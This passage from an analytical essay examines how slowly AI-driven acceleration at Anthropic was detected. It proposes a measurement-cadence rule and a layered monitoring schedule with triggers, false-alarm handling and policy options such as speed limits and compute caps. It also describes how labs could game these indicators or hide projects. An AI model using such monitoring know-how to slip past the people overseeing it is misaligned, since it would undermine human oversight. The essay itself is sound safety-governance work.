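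### Thirteen months and four months

METR's publication came about 13 months after the estimated bend, or 386 days if the bend came on 15 October 2025. The declaration came 118 days, or about four months, after 15 July 2026, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accumulate after the bend | 15 October 2025 to 15 July 2026 | 273 |
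| Anthropic prepares its report, and METR gets ready to start | 15 July to 12 August | 28 |
| METR studies the pace and its causes | 12 August to 29 October | 78 |
| METR finishes its work and publishes | 29 October to 5 November | 7 |
| Anthropic declares the threshold met | 5 to 10 November | 5 |

Most of the difference is the 273 days before 15 July, during which Anthropic was releasing the models whose scores would eventually show the change. The fourth, Fable 5, came out in June, about eight months after the bend. That matches the earlier calculation that a lab needed four scores and eight months for a good chance of detecting a doubled pace. An analyst working only from scores could hardly have been confident much sooner.

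The 13 months also include late 2025, when AI may have contributed too little for the threshold to apply. If AI's contribution grew gradually, Anthropic could have crossed its threshold many months after the bend without anyone having missed anything.

METR's investigation at Anthropic took 78 days, two-thirds of the 118-day delay. However, Anthropic could have decided without METR. It already had an estimate just below 2 for its August report, and it could see METR's findings before the public did. Three days before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. The five days in the last row are therefore a poor measure of how long the company took to decide.

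The delay also depends on who needs the finding. Anthropic's leadership had the private estimate by 14 August at the latest, ten months after the bend. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Readers of Anthropic's system cards learned in late September that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. A government relying on published findings would not have learned until November that the pace had probably doubled.

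Neither figure includes the time faster research took to affect scores. If that took 164 days, as it did at the invented lab, research at Anthropic would have sped up in May 2025, and the total delay until METR's publication would have been about 18 months. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside the company knows when the research behind the first faster models began.

The 118 days contained nearly eight months' worth of progress if the pace had doubled, five months' worth if it was 1.3 times the old pace, and nearly twelve if it had tripled.

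### Late, ambiguous or still unsettled

There is a good case that people noticed the acceleration too late, and Anthropic told its investors as much on 2 November. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. These people study the subject professionally, and the change that surprised them was already a year old by METR's dating.

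Yet Anthropic had been publishing signs of it since the spring, including the staff survey, Mythos Preview's score, the index of work led by Claude, and the system card for Opus 5.5. METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz, who thinks anyone who changed their mind a lot because of it had misjudged the earlier evidence.

This is partly hindsight. In the spring there were good reasons to distrust the survey, and Todd was right to be cautious about a single model. The evidence became less ambiguous over the summer as more models arrived, and by mid-July Anthropic had an indicator at almost exactly 2. From then on, the evidence was better than the company's public wording suggested.

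The size of the acceleration is still unsettled. Not everyone on METR's team agreed that the pace had doubled, and dprkay's alternative, a jump followed by a smaller acceleration, remains possible. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed its threshold by 15 July. If they are right, the delay was shorter than four months. It could even be negative, because Anthropic based its declaration on models that did not exist yet.

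More data may not settle the question quickly, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly too easy for its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's tests of public models and warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The ambiguity in April and the gap between the public and private reports in August need different remedies. In April, Anthropic needed more models or better leading indicators to know how fast it was progressing. In August, it could have given readers a much better idea of its pace just by publishing its central estimate and why it might be too high or too low.

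### How forecasters reacted

Outside forecasters responded within days. Cotra wrote on 6 November that METR's findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most external researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. That team, the AI Futures Project, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's declaration. The update reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Previously, even the author with the shortest timelines had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

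Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. Todd reached similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's data on automation. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's conclusion that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

Forecasts that move by a year or more because of one assessment depend heavily on that assessment being right. If the pace had risen only 1.4-fold, much of the case for 2027 would weaken. The forecasters could not examine the redacted evidence that made METR confident in a higher figure. They had good reason to take METR's judgement seriously, since its staff had seen that evidence and had not expected to find much acceleration. But Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project were all reacting to the same study, so their agreement adds little independent support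 for its findings.

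## How often measurement must run to give a warning

Anthropic's leadership had an estimate of the company's faster pace about ten months after its scores began to climb more steeply. That is early enough if the danger arrives two years after the steeper climb begins and the company can respond in six weeks, but far too late if the danger arrives after three months. A lab therefore has to decide how often to measure by working backwards from when the danger could arrive.

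### The cadence rule

A lab can finish its response in time if:

interval between measurements + analysis + reporting and decision + response < time from first usable signal to danger

A signal is usable once a single measurement can show it. At worst, this happens just after a measurement, so the lab has to wait a full interval to see the signal. If the lab needs several readings to be sure, it has to wait one interval for each.

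The time available depends on how quickly research speeds up. In the earlier growth model, where the formula breaks down T months after onset, the pace climbs from w times to d times its old level in:

time available = T × (1/w − 1/d)

Suppose the lab can first see the change at 1.5 times the old pace, and the danger begins at 3 times. The danger level comes from Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note that considers a tripled pace of software progress extremely dangerous. AI would probably have to automate more than three-quarters of research tasks to triple the pace. If a lab normally halves the computing power it needs each year, a tripled pace would cut it to an eighth, which the note compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no extra training compute.

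The invented lab took 87 days to analyse, report and decide, and needed 120 days to tighten its security. The table applies those times to a slow acceleration and shorter times to two faster ones. It uses the same values of r, the returns to research effort, as earlier.

| Case | Days from 1.5 to 3 times the old pace | Analysis, reporting and decision | Response | Days left for the interval | Measurement needed |
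|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (r = 1.2) | 349 | 87 | 120 | 142 | Quarterly |
| Middle (r = 1.39) | 193 | 28 | 120 | 45 | Monthly |
| Fast (r = 1.9) | 98 | 28 | 60 | 10 | Weekly |

In the middle case, a lab that worked as slowly as the invented one would be late even if it measured every day, because its 207 days of work exceed the 193 available. Monthly measurement is enough only if the lab has prepared well enough to get from an alarm to a decision in four weeks. In the fast case, the lab also has to do half of the security work in advance. If it made these preparations but measured monthly instead of weekly, it could finish 20 days late, at a pace of 3.8.

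Model scores arrive too slowly to give a warning in time in any of these cases. Collecting four scores two months apart takes 243 days, which leaves too little time to respond even in the slow case. Detecting a 1.5-fold pace takes more than four scores.

Seeing the signal sooner usually helps more than measuring more often. If a lab in the middle case noticed nothing until the pace of research had doubled, it would have 96 days of warning instead of 193. Switching from monthly to weekly measurement adds only 23 days.

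### Forethought's two warning signs

Forethought proposes that a lab pause when AI has doubled the lab's pace of software progress, unless the lab already has strong protections, such as security that could stop a state from stealing its models. The lab would measure its progress every two months. The warning sign would be three years' worth of progress (at the 2020–23 pace) within 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. The long period is meant to rule out flukes. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough.

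Averaging over 18 months makes this warning very late. If the old pace is the pace at onset, a lab in the middle case would pass the 18-month test when research was already going almost six times as fast, and a lab in the slow case when it was going about 3.5 times as fast. The six-month test gives an earlier warning. A lab in the middle case would pass it at 2.8 times the old pace, but with two months between measurements, it may not find out until research is going nearly four times as fast.

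Forethought concedes that in a sudden acceleration, little time would pass between research doubling its pace and tripling it, so it adds a test of what AI can do. A lab might give each new model ten research tasks to do alone. If the model can't do five of them, the lab concludes that the model won't speed up research much. If it can, the lab pauses and lets a few employees use the model in a randomised trial and answer a survey. If the lab then decides to continue, it reconsiders every month for six months and sets a new test that would make it pause again.

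This test is the more useful of the two signs because it can give a warning before the pace changes. But it works only if any model that could triple the pace would pass it. A model that needs a person's help on every task might fail all ten and still be very useful to a thousand researchers. The tasks also become outdated quickly. In March 2025, Forethought suggested starting with basic ones, and today's models can do research tasks that take experts hours or days.

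### Reporting to governments

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. To detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, companies would report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient. To help predict whether an acceleration would continue, they would report how they divide research spending among staff and computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Auditors might work inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants.

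The paper leaves open how often companies should report. Under the cadence rule, the quarterly summaries that California and New York require would be frequent enough only for the slow case, even if they contained the right figures.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability and found none. In their review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April, they warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They would like monitoring to resemble quantitative finance. Several statistical models would use frequent data about agents' experiments, failures, computing costs and hiring, and human analysts would adjust the results.

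The gap narrowed a little in September, when OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published usage figures that were about three weeks old.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of thresholds that would trigger a response automatically. Such thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. But they want triggers for reassessment, for example when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index of the work Claude leads rose by about five percentage points a month between March and August, to 26%. At that rate it would pass 50% in January 2027, although the index doesn't measure quite the same thing as that trigger.

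### A layered schedule

A trigger can start an investigation without deciding its outcome. The schedule below uses that idea to combine quick, frequent measurements with a slow, thorough one. The last column shows which parts other people have proposed. The combination, the numbers and the rules for false alarms are new, and no lab has tested them.

| Layer | When | Example of a trigger | What the alarm starts | Published part |
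|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Continuously, with a weekly review | Agent work per person rises by half in four weeks | A check within a week | Metrics from Chan and colleagues; real-time tracking from Sarma and colleagues |
| Fixed tests and staff survey | Monthly, and tests with each new model | A model completes half of the hard tasks, or reported uplift rises 1.8-fold | More tests and interviews within two weeks | Tests from Forethought; survey from Chan and colleagues |
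| Small compute-savings tests | With each major research change | Three months of advances have a combined multiplier of 1.5 | Repeat tests on larger models | Metric from Chan and colleagues, who propose yearly figures |
| Deep study | When two layers raise an alarm, or one shows a very large change | The study cannot rule out a doubled pace | Tighter security, and a hold on larger training runs | Methods from METR's work at Anthropic; a hold during the study from Forethought |

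Software compares each week's agent work in the usage records with the weeks before. If the comparison sets off an alarm, an analyst first checks whether the work is new or has only moved from another project. At OpenAI, agent work per person more than tripled between the start of June and mid-August 2026, which would have set off the alarm.

*Tests and surveys.* Staff tire of answering the same questions, which Chan and colleagues name as one of the main difficulties. A lab with 130 research staff could ask a different third of them each month, but the results would be less precise. If answers vary as much as in the earlier calculation, comparing two groups of 43 can reliably detect only a rise in uplift of 1.8-fold or more, while comparing two full rounds of 130 can detect a 1.4-fold rise. The wording should stay the same from month to month. METR (2026) objected to how Anthropic had framed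 its survey questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The lab should keep its test tasks secret and replace them gradually, so that old and new tasks overlap for a few months. Replacing them often would be expensive. If two people each attempt 50 tasks to measure their difficulty, and each task takes 32 hours, the work requires 3,200 skilled hours. The cost will grow as better models require harder tasks.

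Chan and colleagues also suggest asking about AI's role each time a lab makes a major decision, by adding questions to the form used to approve a training run. An advantage they do not mention is that if faster research leads to more decisions, the lab automatically collects answers more often.

*Compute-savings tests.* If algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, three months of advances multiply efficiency by 1.32. At 1.5 times the old pace, they multiply it by 1.51. Averaging over three months causes some delay here too, so by the time the alarm goes off the true pace would be about 1.7 times the old one in the middle case and 1.9 times in the fast one. These tests also miss gains in the best achievable score. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab may keep finding ways to score 50% on a benchmark with less compute while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%,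 so the lab still needs the hard tasks.

METR's deep study at Anthropic took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The middle and fast cases allow only four weeks for analysis, reporting and decision together. Ten people could put in the same hours in under three weeks, but if they were new to the company, they would waste many of those hours. A lab could save more time by settling the evaluators' access, the list of interviews and the rules for redaction before any alarm.

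While the study runs, the lab should start with steps it can easily reverse, such as postponing a larger training run or withholding new permissions from agents. It should also begin the security work at once, because that takes longest and is useful even if the alarm is false. A full pause can wait for the study's preliminary findings, unless the early evidence is extreme.

### Handling false alarms

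Suppose the usage records, the monthly measurements and the compute-savings tests each produce one false alarm a year, and the lab keeps every alarm open for a month. If the false alarms are independent, two of them will overlap about once every two years, which is a tolerable rate of unnecessary deep studies.

These measures won't be fully independent, though. When a new model arrives, staff use more agents, test scores jump, and people excited about the model report more uplift, often in the same week. These changes may reflect a real acceleration or mostly enthusiasm. The compute-savings tests are the best check, because enthusiasm does not reduce the computing power a small model needs.

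Waiting for a second alarm also takes time, and in the fast case the lab has only ten days to spare. A single very large change should therefore be enough to give a warning.

An analyst who closes an alarm should write down the explanation and what they expect to see over the next month if it is right. If agent hours rose because a team was moving old code to a new system, the hours should fall when the team finishes. If they don't, the analyst should reopen the alarm. Forethought's six monthly reviews would be a sensible minimum after a serious alarm. Nobody should be able to change a trigger while an alarm is open, and an outside evaluator should see every alarm, including those the lab dismissed.

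### Gaming and secrecy

People distort a measure when something depends on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues cite Meta, which entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking to look better. A company facing restrictions would instead want its research to look slower, and could easily do this. For example, it could have an employee click "approve" at each step of an agent's work, so that the work no longer counted as needing only high-level supervision.

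Several measures together are harder to distort than one, especially if they include computing costs and payroll, which accountants already audit. Most triggers in the schedule also start only an investigation, so the company gains less by avoiding them. These defences would probably catch a company that rounds its figures down, but they would do much less against one that hides a project. Governments would need inspectors or whistleblowers to find a hidden project.

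Secrecy is a more immediate problem, because companies have legitimate reasons for it. When Anthropic redacted the November assessment, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it, so readers at least know where material is missing.

Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which companies give the government detailed figures and the public a general account. Some participants at their workshop had found companies quite willing to share information informally, and a strict legal duty might end that by giving company lawyers more control. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Totals would protect secrets but hide a sharp acceleration at a single company, which is the event that matters most here. If one of five equally weighted companies doubles its pace and the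 others don't change, the average rises by only 20%. Regulators therefore need each company's figures, even if the public sees only the average.

### Ignored alarms and unsettled disputes

Frequent alarms may lose their effect. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of them. An alarm with no assigned response is easy to ignore. Under the schedule, someone has to act within a week, and the task is small enough that people will probably do it. It is harder to predict whether a company's leadership would keep postponing a valuable training run after a third false alarm.

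Toner and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. Participants who expected an explosion and participants who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. If AI automates more tasks every month, the first group sees a strengthening feedback loop, and the second sees AI using up the easy tasks before it stalls. Some also expect researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do, so research could go very fast with people still central to it.

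The most informative evidence may also come last. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting strategy. There may be few data on the top rungs until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. If AI took 18 months to go from the first rung to the second and nine months from the second to the third, it might reach the fourth in only four or five more.

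I think this objection is right about forecasting but less damaging to warnings. A lab can tighten security when the pace of progress doubles without knowing whether progress will explode or level off. It does need to know that before accepting a year-long pause, so the disagreement will matter for that decision. The lab could reduce the disagreement by asking people on both sides, before the results arrive, which results would change their minds. Despite their differences, Toner's participants agreed that better indicators would be valuable.

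### Relying less on detection

If full automation tripled the pace of AI research on the first day, no measurement interval would be short enough to give a warning. Some proposals therefore call for a lab to act before it detects an acceleration.

A lab could set thresholds on forecasts, predicting how much each planned model will speed up its research and having the protections ready before training ends. Forethought gives the example of a lab that expects a training run of 10^28 operations to triple its pace of software progress and one of 10^29 to make it five times as fast. Regulators could then base security requirements on the size of the run, which they can know in advance. But such forecasts are hard to make accurately. Sarma and colleagues cite a forecasting exercise from 2021–23 in which both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on several benchmarks.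 If a forecast that the pace will double could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, the true pace might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the current one, and the lab would have to prepare for the higher figure.

In its 2025 comments on the US government's AI action plan, METR also suggested preparing rules based on scale, such as mandatory reporting of training runs above a certain size and outside oversight of companies' safety plans. Officials could apply such rules without measuring the pace of research, but the rules might miss a software-driven explosion, in which a lab improves its AI quickly without larger training runs.

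A safety margin is simpler. The lab keeps the danger level at 3 but acts at a lower pace, calculated with the cadence rule. A lab in the middle case that measures monthly and then needs 207 days would have to act at a pace of 1.35. It could not reliably measure such a small change, since even METR's study of Anthropic gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. With such a wide margin, the lab would be acting on suspicion most of the time, so it would need precautions it could sustain permanently.

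Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Forethought proposes that each lab set its own speed limit, based on how fast it could advance while its safety procedures still kept up. The lab could exceed the limit if it would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious competitor, and it could raise the limit later. These exceptions make the proposal more realistic but much weaker, because most labs consider at least one competitor less cautious than themselves.

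Enforcing a speed limit on AI progress still requires measuring that progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 15.5 points a year, and the limit is twice that, or about 7.8 points a quarter. With 2 points of noise in each score, a lab progressing at the normal pace would appear to break the limit in about one quarter in twelve. A lab progressing at three times the normal pace would appear to stay within the limit equally often.

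The great advantage of a limit is that it gives the lab a strong reason to measure quickly. If the lab may not begin its next large training run until it has shown that the last model stayed within the limit, a late result delays the run instead of the warning. Such delays also mean that useful advances reach society later, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such limits to slow every company except a favoured one.

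Governments could also limit the computing power that companies give to automated research. Chan and colleagues want data centre operators to have procedures ready for pausing particular research workloads, and operators' records could show within days whether a company had complied. But a fixed limit would gradually become less strict as software improved and the same chips could run more AI researchers. To keep it equally strict, officials would have to lower it in step with these efficiency gains, and they would need the results of the compute-savings tests to know how far to lower it.
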